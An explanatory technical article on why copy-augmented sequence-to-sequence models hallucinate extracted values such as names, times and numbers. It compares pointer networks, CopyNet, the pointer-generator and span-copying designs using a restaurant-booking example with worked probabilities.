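# Value hallucination in sequence generators that copy from their input, and what gated extraction does about it

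## What is value hallucination in a model that copies from its input?

Value hallucination occurs when a text generator that is meant to extract facts from an input text, the source, is asked for a detail such as a name, time, price or number and returns one that the source neither states nor implies. The wrong value usually looks right, which is why the error worries people who build booking assistants, invoice readers and scientific databases. For example, *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a collection of solar-cell results that a language model extracts from research papers. The paper cites the "plausible-looking numbers" that the model makes up as one reason for the database's automatic checks.

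Take the request "Book a table at the Curry Garden for four, then a taxi to the Garden House". A booking system has four slots, or named fields, to fill from it. Suppose the model fills them like this:

| Slot | Value in the source | Value returned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant name | Curry Garden | Curry House | stitched, hence hallucinated |
| Number of people | four | 4 | normalized, correct |
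| Booking time | none | 18:00 | hallucinated |
| Taxi destination | Garden House | Curry Garden | misassigned |

The user never mentioned a time, so "18:00" is the simplest kind of hallucinated value. "Curry House" is also hallucinated, because its two words never appear together in the source and no available restaurant has that name. The taxi destination is a real value in the wrong slot, so the taxi would take the diners back to where they ate. "4" is correct and should not be counted as an error.

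Published examples are similar. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows a machine-written summary that begins "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The news article behind it names Khan as a likely rival in the coming election and Boris Johnson as the current mayor, so the summarizer attached the office to the wrong man. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) includes a summary in which the tennis player Andy Murray beats Bedene. Murray had beaten Dominic Thiem; the article mentions Aljaz Bedene only because he had beaten Thiem at an earlier event. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) accept a harmless change, where a crash report says "all three vehicles" and the summary says "three-car".

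### True of the world, false to the source

A value can be true and still be a hallucination if it does not match the source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. Researchers call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopted this usage from Maynez and colleagues.

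A slot value should be judged only by whether it is faithful to the request. The request gives no time, so 18:00 would be unfaithful even if the Curry Garden opens then and the user has that time in mind. Knowledge of restaurants cannot establish what this user wants.

In summarization, it is less clear that adding information missing from the input is an error. One system in the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues dated the London mayoral election to 2016. The article never gives the year, but 2016 is correct, and the journalist who wrote the reference summary also included it. Maynez and colleagues defend such additions when they are true and improve the summary, and *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) examines which added entities are true. But this defence covers few cases, because more than 90% of the material that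 the summarizers in the 2020 study added from outside the article was wrong.

A second distinction, between contradicting the source and adding to it, is confusing because its terms now have two meanings. Ji and colleagues illustrate the original meaning with a record for the Pickwick Hotel that lists a moderate price range. A sentence that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the record (an "intrinsic" hallucination), and a sentence that places it in San Diego adds to the record (an "extrinsic" one). *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses the words this way. But *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme in which "intrinsic" covers anything not supported by the information supplied with the request, while "extrinsic" refers to what the model should have learned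 in pretraining. The booking time "18:00" is extrinsic under the old scheme and intrinsic under the new one, so rates of "extrinsic hallucinations" from 2020 and 2026 may not measure the same thing.

### The plain string test

If the source is the yardstick, the simplest test is to search it for the value and flag whatever the search does not find. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) turns this into an error rate for names:

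$$NE_{ER} = \frac{|\text{names in the output that the source document lacks}|}{|\text{all names in the output}|}$$

*Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) likewise treats names that are absent from the source as hallucinated. This test is still commonly used. For example, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which uses a language model to extract the reasoning from court judgments, deletes any reference in the output that does not appear in the judgment.

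The test over-counts hallucinations because the source and the output can write the same value differently, as with "four" and "4". It also under-counts them because a misassigned value such as "Curry Garden" appears in the source. A word-by-word search misses "Curry House" too, since both of its words are in the source.

Neither weakness is rare in practice. *LingVarBench* (2025), a benchmark built on phone calls, accepts 12345 as the correct reading of "one two three four five", and 90210 for a caller who starts with "seven oh" and then corrects it. In the collection of BBC news summaries that Zhao and colleagues used, 55% of the summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain a quantity that also appears in the article. A string search would therefore flag the quantities in most of the summaries that have any, even though professional journalists wrote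 the summaries. Some of the flags would be correct, since journalists do add facts from outside the article.

Loosening the match reduces the over-count of hallucinations but worsens the under-count. *CHI* (2026) ignores upper and lower case and expands acronyms, which is fairly safe. The 2022 name metric goes further and accepts partial overlaps, so a shortened form of "Barack Hussein Obama II" still counts as a match, but "Curry House" can also pass because "Curry" matches. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) addresses the under-count. Its checker for business documents looks for an amount near a label such as "Total:" and gives a lower score to an amount in the wrong place. This suits invoices, but a spoken request has no labels, only phrases like "a taxi to".

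### How a sequence generator writes a value

A model can have the whole source as its input and still write something that isn't in it. This comes from how the older generators, which copying was meant to fix, turn input into output.

A sequence-to-sequence model turns one string of tokens into another. Tokens were whole words in the early systems and are often pieces of words in later ones. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that the model can write. The model's encoder reads the source and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. Its decoder writes the output one token at a time.

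In the version that See and colleagues set out, each output token takes the following steps. The decoder compares its current state with the vector $h_i$ of every source word and computes a score $e_i$ for each. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number $e$ to each score and dividing by the total:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

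A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights, called the attention, measure how much each source word contributes at this step. The model uses them to average the source vectors into a context vector, $h^* = \sum_i a_i h_i$. A second softmax uses the context vector and the decoder's state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

When the model fills the restaurant slot, it may correctly place nearly all its attention on "Curry". But the output layer receives a blend of numbers, not the word itself. It has to recover the word by picking the vocabulary entry that best matches those numbers, and most problems with names start at this step.

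Greedy decoding means writing the most probable token at every step. The perovskite database uses this method, also called temperature 0, while See and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and chooses among them at the end. Greedy decoding removes randomness but doesn't prevent errors. If "18:00" is the most probable value for the booking time, the model will write it every time, even if it is wrong. Softmax assigns probabilities that sum to 1 whether or not the source contains an answer, so there is always a most probable token to write. The model can leave a slot empty only if its developers gave it a way to express "none" and trained it to use that.

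During training, the model receives a source and a reference output, usually written by a person, and the network is adjusted to make each reference token $w^*$ more probable. This reduces the loss, $-\log P(w^*)$, averaged over the output. The loss has no term for whether $w^*$ comes from the source, so, as Maynez and colleagues point out, a model can assign a good probability to text that its input does not support. The decoder also receives the previous word of the reference at each training step, but in use it receives the previous word of its own output, including any mistakes.

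### Why rare names and numbers go wrong

The simplest cause is a vocabulary that lacks the word. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) explains that early translation systems listed only the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent words of a language and wrote "unk" for everything else. The paper's own system translated "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis" into a French phrase with three unks in it. According to the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a vocabulary of 30,000 words fails to cover 2.9% of running text, and many of the missing words are names.

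A larger vocabulary is not enough. Luong and colleagues report that names and numbers still caused trouble with 500,000 words, and in See and colleagues' summarization tests, a plain model with 150,000 words scored slightly below one with 50,000. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) instead splits rare words into pieces so that a fixed vocabulary can spell any word, but a model that can spell the correct name, "Thiem", may still write "Bedene".

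That second kind of mistake comes from the vectors. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. This is useful in general but bad for names, because one country or surname can appear almost anywhere another can. *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) describes a system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into Japanese as "I'm from Norway". *Taming Recurrent Neural Networks for Better Summarization*, the blog post that accompanied the paper by See and colleagues, mentions Anna becoming Emily and Delhi becoming Mumbai. Its explanation, offered as a conjecture, is that such words are clustered together.

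Frequency then tips the balance. Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, took apart a case in which an Uzbek sentence about the scientist Anthony Fauci came out in English with the name James Chan. Before the softmax, each word $e$ gets the score

$$\|W_e\| \, \|\tilde{h}\| \cos\theta + b_e$$

where $\cos\theta$ measures how well the word's vector $W_e$ fits the context $\tilde{h}$, $\|W_e\|$ is the length of that vector, and $b_e$ is a constant for the word. Fauci had the better fit (0.154 against 0.144) and the better constant. But vectors of frequent words tend to be longer, and Chan, the more frequent name in the training data, had a length of 5.25 against 4.69. The totals were 13.2 for Chan and 12.8 for Fauci, which makes Chan about one and a half times as probable. Their baseline systems also turned 34 deaths into 700 and Kenya into Myanmar.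 When they fixed all the vectors to one length, the 34 and Kenya came out right. Fauci came out as "UNK UNK", and took a further component, one that links each output word directly to the source word.

### Why copying came in

This is a roundabout way to repeat a word that is already in the input. In *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) argued that models of this kind rely too heavily on a representation of meaning, when names and dates need something closer to rote repetition. A person who hears "my name is Chandralekha" can answer "Nice to meet you, Chandralekha" without having heard the name before. The paper's model, CopyNet, adds a copy layer, which gives probability to words because they occur in the source.

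They tested it on artificial rules that told the model what to do with random strings of up to 15 symbols. Every symbol was in the vocabulary, so missing words could not be to blame for a failure. An answer counted only if it was exactly right (figures in percent):

| What the rule requires | Plain encoder and decoder | With attention | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the string | 100 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
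| Repeat the string | 3.3 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| Repeat the string twice | 1.5 | 22.3 | 98.3 |
| Repeat one of two strings, drop the other | 2.9 | 40.7 | 68.2 |
| Repeat both strings | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.5 |

Gains on real dialogue were smaller. Eric and Manning (2017), in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*, built a restaurant-booking system and scored how well the names and details in its replies matched the expected ones. Adding copying to the model with attention raised the score from 67.1 to 71.6. A simpler model without attention scored 69.7, so the gain over the best system without copying was about two points. The dataset uses only 1,229 different words, so there were probably fewer errors for copying to fix than there would be in news.

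In the artificial test, CopyNet scored lowest on the rule that gives it two strings and requires it to copy only one. The request for a table at the Curry Garden and a taxi to the Garden House poses much the same task, but it is harder because both names contain "Garden".

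## How does a copy layer choose between copying a word and generating one?

The first copy layers made no such choice, because they could only copy. In the plain generator, attention gives every source word a weight, and the model then averages the source vectors by those weights. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, describe how the average can mislead: if "January" and "March" get equal weights, the blend may lie closest to "February". Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, left out the averaging and used the weights themselves as the output. Their network compares the vector $h_j$ of each source position with the decoder's state $s$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

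$$e_j = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 s), \qquad P(\text{position } j) = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. "Curry" is the sixth word of the booking request, so if position 6 gets the most probability, the network outputs "Curry". There is one possible output for each position in the source, so the network can output "February" only if the source contains that word.

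Vinyals and colleagues built the pointer network for geometry problems, not text. In one test, models received 50 random points and had to list the ones on the outer boundary in order. A plain encoder-decoder got the list exactly right in 1.9% of cases, a model with attention in 38.9%, and the pointer network in 72.6%. The idea for the pointer network came from inspecting the attention model, whose attention weights already fell on the correct points. That model's output layer was evidently losing information contained in those weights.

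A pointer network learns from the correct input position for each output. In geometry, an algorithm can supply these positions, but with text someone has to work out where each reference word came from. The network also has no separate vocabulary to generate words from, so it could copy "Curry Garden" from the input but could not write "4" for "four" or reply "Your table is booked".

### Hard gates and their labels

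In early 2016, two papers with several authors in common kept the vocabulary and added a copy gate. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, compute the probability of generating a word as

$$P(\text{generate}) = \sigma\big(v \cdot (W_h s + W_e x + W_c h^* + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The inputs are the decoder's state $s$, the vector $x$ of the word it has just written, and the context vector $h^*$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and −2 becomes 0.12. When generating is more probable than copying, the summarizer writes the best word in its vocabulary. Otherwise it copies the source word with the most attention. This is a hard gate, since each output word comes entirely from either the vocabulary or the source.

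*Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar gate but chooses the output differently. Its pointer softmax multiplies every vocabulary probability by the gate's value $d$ and every position probability by $1-d$, then selects the word or position with the highest result.

Scoring each occurrence separately can let a generated word win even when the gate favors copying. Suppose the gate gives copying a probability of 0.6, and the attention is split evenly between the two occurrences of "Garden" in the booking request. Each occurrence then scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the vocabulary distribution gives another word 0.9, that word scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and wins, even though the two occurrences of "Garden" total 0.60. Merity and colleagues object that the pointer softmax does not combine a word's probability as a copy with its probability as a generated word.

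Training a hard gate takes extra information. For each reference word $w^*$, the loss covers only one route:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log\big[P(\text{generate})\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w^*)\big] & \text{if the label is "generate"} \\ -\log\big[(1-P(\text{generate}))\, a_{j^*}\big] & \text{if the label is "copy from position } j^*\text{"} \end{cases}$$

Reference summaries do not come with such labels, so both teams used rules to create them. Nallapati and colleagues labelled a word as a copy only if it was missing from the vocabulary, and if it occurred several times in the source, they chose the first occurrence. For translation, Gulcehre and colleagues first looked for the missing word in the source sentence, then for a dictionary translation of it, and if both failed, they used the position with the most attention.

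These rules can train the model to copy from the wrong place or to generate a word it should copy. If "Garden" were missing from the vocabulary, the first-occurrence rule would train the model to copy the "Garden" in the taxi destination, "Garden House", from "Curry Garden". "Curry" is common enough to be in most vocabularies, where the rule would label it as a word to generate.

The rules can also produce few examples of copying. In the headline data that Gulcehre and colleagues used, labelling missing words as copies gave only 2.7 copy labels per 100 training examples, while labelling names instead gave 161. Yet compared with a model without copying, the gain on ROUGE-1, which scores the words a summary shares with a reference, was only 0.32 points with missing words and 0.22 with names. The team suspected that the gains were small because its data preparation had replaced every name with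 a number shared across documents, so no name was rare any more.

The same design did better on two other tasks. When the task was to pick the least frequent of seven words, an artificial test, the pointer softmax cut the error rate from 48.2% to 17.4%. In English-to-French translation, it raised BLEU, a score for phrases shared with a reference translation, from 20.19 to 23.76.

### CopyNet: one softmax for both

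CopyNet, which Gu and colleagues published at about the same time, needs no copy labels. It has no separate gate either. Each vocabulary word gets a score for being generated, $\psi_g$, and each source word gets a score for being copied, $\psi_c$. All the scores go into a single softmax:

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(w)} + \sum_{j:\,x_j = w} e^{\psi_c(x_j)}\Big)$$

The sum runs over every position $j$ where the source word $x_j$ is $w$, and $Z$ is the total of all the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to 1. A word missing from the vocabulary has only its copy term.

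Suppose there are three candidates: generating "Golden", a frequent word in restaurant names, with a score of 2; generating "Curry", with a score of 0; and copying "Curry", with a score of 3. The exponentials of these scores are 7.4, 1.0 and 20.1. "Curry" gets 21.1 out of 28.5, or 74%, and "Golden" gets the other 26%. Copying accounts for 20.1 out of 28.5, or 71%, and this share acts as a soft gate. It is a by-product of the scores, and raising any one score lowers the probability of every other candidate.

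That competition also teaches the model when to copy and when to generate, without labels for that choice. If the reference word occurs in the source, training raises both its copy score and its generation score. Otherwise, training lowers the copy scores, because they add to $Z$ without adding to the reference word's score. Gu and colleagues report that one of the two modes usually dominates at each step.

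CopyNet has another component, the selective read, for copying several words in a row. After the model copies "Curry", the decoder receives the usual vector for that word and the encoder's vector for the place where the word stood. Gu and colleagues hypothesize that this second vector carries information about position, which makes the next word in the source, "Garden", more likely to follow. Their main evidence is that CopyNet can copy long runs of words missing from its vocabulary, where it can't rely on word meanings.

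### The pointer-generator, step by step

Many later summarizers built on the pointer-generator of See and colleagues. It has an explicit soft gate and reuses the attention as its copy distribution, whereas CopyNet learns separate copy scores. At each step, it first computes the attention $a_i$, the context vector $h^*$ and the vocabulary probabilities $P_{\text{vocab}}$, as the plain generator does. It computes the attention scores with the pointer network's formula, adding a constant inside the tanh.

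The copy layer adds two computations. First, the gate works out the generation probability from the context vector, the decoder's state $s$ and the vector $x$ of the previous word:

$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_{h^*}^\top h^* + w_s^\top s + w_x^\top x + b_{\text{ptr}})$$

Then the model adds up the attention on every occurrence of a word $w$ in the source, which gives a total $A(w)$, and mixes the two distributions:

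$$A(w) = \sum_{j:\,x_j = w} a_j, \qquad P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\, A(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

$A(w)$ is zero for a word that the source lacks, just as $P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$ is zero for a word that the vocabulary lacks.

Consider the step at which the model should write the first word of the restaurant name. Suppose the terms inside the sigmoid add up to −1.39, so that $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.20. This is close to the average of 0.17 that See and colleagues measured when their trained model wrote summaries. The final probability of each word is then 0.20 times its vocabulary probability plus 0.80 times its attention:

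| Word | Vocabulary probability | Attention, all occurrences | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.684 |
| Garden | 0.10 | 0.06 + 0.03 | 0.092 |
| Golden | 0.30 | 0 | 0.060 |
| House | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| All other words | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.138 |

Without the copy layer, "Golden" would have scored fifteen times as high as "Curry". With it, "Curry" scores much higher than "Golden", and would still score 0.68 if it weren't in the vocabulary. The copy layer also differs from the pointer softmax in how it handles "Garden", which the pointer softmax would treat as three separate candidates with scores of 0.048, 0.024 and 0.020.

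The loss is still $-\log P(w^*)$, now with the mixed probability, and it trains the gate without any labels. The effect of the gate on the reference word's probability is

$$\frac{\partial P(w^*)}{\partial p_{\text{gen}}} = P_{\text{vocab}}(w^*) - A(w^*)$$

For "Curry" this is 0.02 − 0.85 = −0.83. A lower $p_{\text{gen}}$ would make the right word more probable, so training pushes the gate towards copying. If the reference gives the number of people as "4" and the source has "four", $A$ is zero and training pushes the gate towards generating. For a word like "Garden", where the two values are 0.10 and 0.09, training barely moves the gate.

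The model can therefore copy words that are in its vocabulary, not only those missing from it. See and colleagues give an example from a news story about Nigeria, in which the new president's administration is confident that it can "thwart criminals". Their plain model wrote that it would "destabilize nigeria's economy", while the pointer-generator copied "thwart" from the story. The word was in the vocabulary but rare, so the labels of Nallapati and colleagues would have marked it as a word to generate.

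Because the copy layer learns without labels, the loss does not specify which occurrence of a word to copy. Attention on either "Garden" counts equally towards writing "Garden", even if only one of them belongs to the slot.

The gate adds only 1,153 parameters to a model of 21.5 million. The pointer-generator needed fewer than 230,000 training steps, compared with about 600,000 for the plain model. See and colleagues preferred an explicit gate to CopyNet's shared softmax because a single number can raise or lower the probability of all the copied words at once.

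### Other ways to build a soft gate

The gate of See and colleagues takes the average that the attention scores produce as input, but not the individual scores. A year earlier, Merity and colleagues had put the gate inside the attention softmax. Their model predicts the next word of a running text and can copy from the words before it. The softmax contains one extra entry, the sentinel, whose probability goes to generating a word from the vocabulary. If a sentinel with a score of 1 joins three source words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, and the remaining 0.20 goes to generating. When no source word scores well, the sentinel's share grows. The argument for this design is that the decoder's fixed-size state cannot keep track of hundreds of earlier words, so a gate that relies on the state alone may not detect whether the right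 word is there to copy.

A soft gate can also be trained with labels. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, mix the two distributions much as the pointer-generator does, but train the gate on labels that mark when to copy. For their New York Times data, they ran a name recognizer over articles and summaries and labelled people, places, organizations and miscellaneous names as copies, along with words missing from the vocabulary. They did not include times and quantities among the labelled types, which would be a serious gap in a booking system. A survey by Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2018), *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, lists this model among those with a hard switch. That classification fits the training, where each label is either 0 or 1, but the model's output formula is a mixture.

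The exact form of the gate may make little difference. Pointer designs largely fell out of favour as self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, took over. Godey and Artzi (2026) revived them in small modern models in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, where their gate matched or slightly outperformed a sigmoid gate and a shared softmax. However, their comparison concerns general language modelling and does not test whether extracted values are correct.

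### Copying whole spans

All the designs so far copy one word at a time. To write "Curry Garden", the model has to copy "Curry" and then decide again whether to copy and from where. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Copying Networks*, argue that these separate decisions can break up a phrase by dropping a word or inserting an unrelated one. In the headline data they used, 57.7% of the words were copied from the input, and copies of more than one word in a row accounted for 28.1%.

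Their model, SeqCopyNet, can copy a whole span in one action. A gate first computes the probability of copying, $p_c$. If the model copies, one pointer selects the start of the span, and a second pointer, which takes the start into account, selects the end:

$$P(\text{copy words } i \text{ to } j) = p_c \cdot P_{\text{start}}(i) \cdot P_{\text{end}}(j \mid i)$$

For the restaurant name, the start is word 6 and the end is word 7. The model outputs "Curry Garden" as a unit, so it cannot switch to "House" after "Curry". The decoder then processes the copied words one by one, without outputting anything, so that its state is up to date when it generates the next word.

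The possible benefit of copying a span grows with the length of the name. A hard gate requires two decisions per word, whether to copy and from where, so a five-word name requires ten. Copying a span requires three decisions, whatever its length. If each decision were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the model would copy the full name correctly 60% of the time word by word and 86% of the time as a span. The real difference is probably smaller, because the second word of a name is easier to find once the model has copied the first.

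SeqCopyNet needs more supervision than the pointer-generator because its loss uses the start and end of every copied span in the reference. Zhou and colleagues limited these spans to five words in training. They compared SeqCopyNet with a word-by-word copier based on the pointer softmax, using headlines that kept their rare words and numbers. On ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the model without copying scored 24.18, the word-by-word copier 24.41 and SeqCopyNet 24.93. For writing questions about a passage, span copying raised BLEU from 12.18 to 13.02.

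These gains are modest, and neither score measures names and numbers separately, so the sample outputs are more informative. Given a report on the death of Guyana's president Cheddi Jagan, the word-by-word copier wrote "guyana 's president jagan dies at 78", while SeqCopyNet copied the full name. Copying a span keeps its words together, but the model can still get the boundaries wrong. In a headline about seafood exports, SeqCopyNet copied "product exporting countries annually", which is one word too many.

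Later work dealt with other weaknesses of the method. A model can produce the same output in several ways, for example by copying "Curry Garden" as one span or as two single words, so *Copy that! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans* (2020) introduced a training objective that favours long spans. In *CopyNext*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2020) objected that copy layers which add up probabilities by word keep no record of where a word came from. Their model links each copied span to its exact place in the source, a form of grounding, and they used it to extract names that sit inside longer names. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added span copying to existing language models without retraining them, with separate decisions about when to start copying, how far to go and when to stop.

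The table lists the main designs. A "yes" in the third column means the model can still write words that are not in the source.

| Design | Type of gate | Words outside the source? | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer network | None, always copies | No | Correct source positions |
| Switching generator-pointer | Hard | Yes | Output words, plus copy labels made by rule |
| Pointer softmax | Hard, highest single score wins | Yes | Output words, plus copy labels made by rule |
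| CopyNet | Soft, implied by a shared softmax | Yes | Output words alone |
| Pointer sentinel | Soft, an extra entry in the attention | Yes | Output words alone |
| Pointer-generator | Soft, a separate sigmoid | Yes | Output words alone |
| SeqCopyNet | Hard, one word or one span | Yes | Output words, plus marked spans |

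## Why can a hallucinated value pass a copy gate?

A soft gate never shuts completely, so at every step some probability still goes to words that the source lacks. The attention on such a word is zero, which leaves only the vocabulary's part of the pointer-generator's mixture:

$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

The sigmoid that produces $p_{\text{gen}}$ and the softmax that produces $P_{\text{vocab}}$ can get very close to 0 but never reach it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a softmax's $n$ scores differ by at most $\delta$, each entry gets a probability of at least $e^{-\delta}/n$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a $\delta$ of 20, that is about four in a hundred trillion. Any time of day in the vocabulary could therefore turn up in the booking, though a chance this small hardly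 matters in practice.

The upper limit is more useful. Adding up the probabilities of all the words outside the source gives

$$\sum_{w \notin \text{source}} P(w) \;=\; p_{\text{gen}} \sum_{w \notin \text{source}} P_{\text{vocab}}(w) \;\le\; p_{\text{gen}}$$

See and colleagues measured an average generation probability of 0.17. At that value, words outside the source share at most 17% of the probability, so a model that sampled each word would write an outside word at most 17% of the time. Greedy decoding, however, picks the most probable word, so the 83% that goes to copying does little to prevent an outside word when many source words share it.

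### When a word from outside the source wins

An outside word $h$ wins greedy decoding if it is the vocabulary's top choice and if, for every source word $w$,

$$p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(h) \;>\; (1-p_{\text{gen}})\, A(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

Suppose the user never mentioned a booking time, $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.17, the vocabulary distribution gives "18:00" a probability of 0.8, and no source word has more than 0.10 of the attention. "18:00" then gets a probability of 0.17 × 0.8 = 0.136. A source word gets at most 0.83 × 0.10 = 0.083 from copying and, because the vocabulary distribution has only 0.2 left for all other words, at most 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034 from generation, for a total of 0.117. The model therefore writes "18:00", even though the gate gives 83% of the weight to copying.

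Attention spread this thinly is plausible here because the request has 13 different words and none of them is a time. If the source does contain the value and the right word gets 0.85 of the attention, copying alone gives that word a probability of 0.71, while no outside word can get more than 0.17. At this setting of the gate, any source word with more than 0.17/0.83, or 20.5%, of the attention is more probable than every outside word. Once $p_{\text{gen}}$ passes 0.5, no amount of attention guarantees this.

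Lowering $p_{\text{gen}}$ further does not help when the booking time is missing. At 0.05, the probability of "18:00" falls to 0.04, below that of any source word with 0.10 of the attention, so the model copies a source word instead. The most likely one is "four", which would turn the party size into a booking time of four o'clock. Leaving the slot empty requires a separate decision, which a slot gate makes.

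The right word also gets less attention in a longer source. Suppose it scores 5 points higher than every other word. It gets 91% of the attention in a source of 16 words, 27% in one of 400 words and less than 4% in one of 4,000. At that length, with the same gate and vocabulary probabilities as before, a wrong time would be more probable than the right one. The right word would need a lead of 10.6 points instead of 5 to keep 91% of the attention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

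Veličković and colleagues prove that if the scores have fixed limits, the attention on every item shrinks towards zero as the source grows. The pointer-generator's scores have such limits, because tanh limits each term before the fixed weights $v$ add them up. How soon this becomes a problem depends on the spread of the scores. When the language model Gemma 2B read about 4,000 tokens of code, the spread averaged 5.7 across its attention heads, the parts of the model that each compute their own attention. This suggests that a lead of 5 is realistic, although the heads produce internal weights and not a copy distribution. See and colleagues cut their articles to 400 tokens, which kept the problem small. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with α-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens zero attention, so the attention need not spread out as the source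 grows.

### Wrong values made of the right words

One way to stop a model from writing words that aren't in its source is to remove ordinary words from its vocabulary. *A sequence-to-sequence approach for document-level relation extraction* (2022) describes a model whose vocabulary holds only special tokens, such as a marker for "drug". The model has to copy everything else, so it could not write "18:00" unless the source contained it.

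It could still write "Curry House". The 13 different words of the request allow 169 two-word outputs. Only 15 of these occur in the request, and the other 154 are stitched. A well-trained model will give most of the stitched outputs very little probability, but the copying formula excludes none of them, because each step applies only to single words.

Repeated words make stitching easier. After the pointer-generator copies "Garden", its decoder receives the same vector whichever occurrence the attention was on. In the source, "for" follows one occurrence and "House" follows the other. If the decoder's state doesn't preserve which occurrence was copied, the model may output "Curry Garden House" as the restaurant's name. CopyNet's selective read should reduce this risk because it gives the decoder the encoder's vector for the copied position.

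The vocabulary distribution can also tip the choice between two source words. Suppose the model has written "Curry", $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.3, and the probabilities for the next word are these:

| Word | Attention | Vocabulary probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.365 |
| House | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.420 |

The copy layer favours "Garden", but the generator outputs "House" because that word often follows "Curry". The upper limit on words from outside the source doesn't prevent this, since "House" is in the source.

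In summaries, the gate does open at the joins between copied fragments, where See and colleagues found $p_{\text{gen}}$ to be among its highest. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, analysed the same trained model and found that generating becomes more likely the larger the grammatical break between one word and the next. A name has little or no such break inside it, so the gate probably stays closer to copying there than at the end of a clause.

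Stitching is a bigger problem for numbers when tokens are pieces of words. If a source has a train leaving at 12:30 and arriving at 18:00, a model that copies one piece at a time can combine them into "12:00" or "18:30". It copies each piece correctly but returns a time that isn't in the source.

Yan, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Generative Framework for Various NER Subtasks*, measured some errors of this kind. Their model extracts names by pointing to one word at a time, with no restriction on the order. Across eight datasets, the positions within a name were not in increasing order in 0.03% to 1.02% of predictions. The highest rate came from patients' forum posts about drug side effects. These rates are reassuringly low, but they would not count "Curry House", whose words are in the right order at positions 6 and 16. Some names in the task have gaps between their words, so a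 gap alone doesn't make a prediction invalid.

A model that copies a whole span can't stitch that span together from separate parts of the input. Singh and colleagues do this with a special output that means "copy the next word too", so the model only has to point to the first word of a name. They tested the models on names nested inside other names, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of correct names that the model finds. The plain generator scored 75.4, a word-by-word copier scored 83.5 and the span copier scored 86.7.

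### Values cut short or repeated

To end a value, a generator has to write something that is not part of it, usually an end marker from the vocabulary. If the marker scores higher than "Garden" after the model has copied "Curry" from "Curry Garden", the extracted restaurant name is just "Curry". A string search won't detect the error, because "Curry" is in the source.

Summarizers rely heavily on the vocabulary to end a sentence. In the test summaries of Wilber and colleagues, $p_{\text{gen}}$, the weight given to the vocabulary over copying, averaged 0.915 for sentence-ending punctuation and about 0.17 for everything else (calculated from their figures). See and colleagues also found high values where the model cut a copied sentence short with a period.

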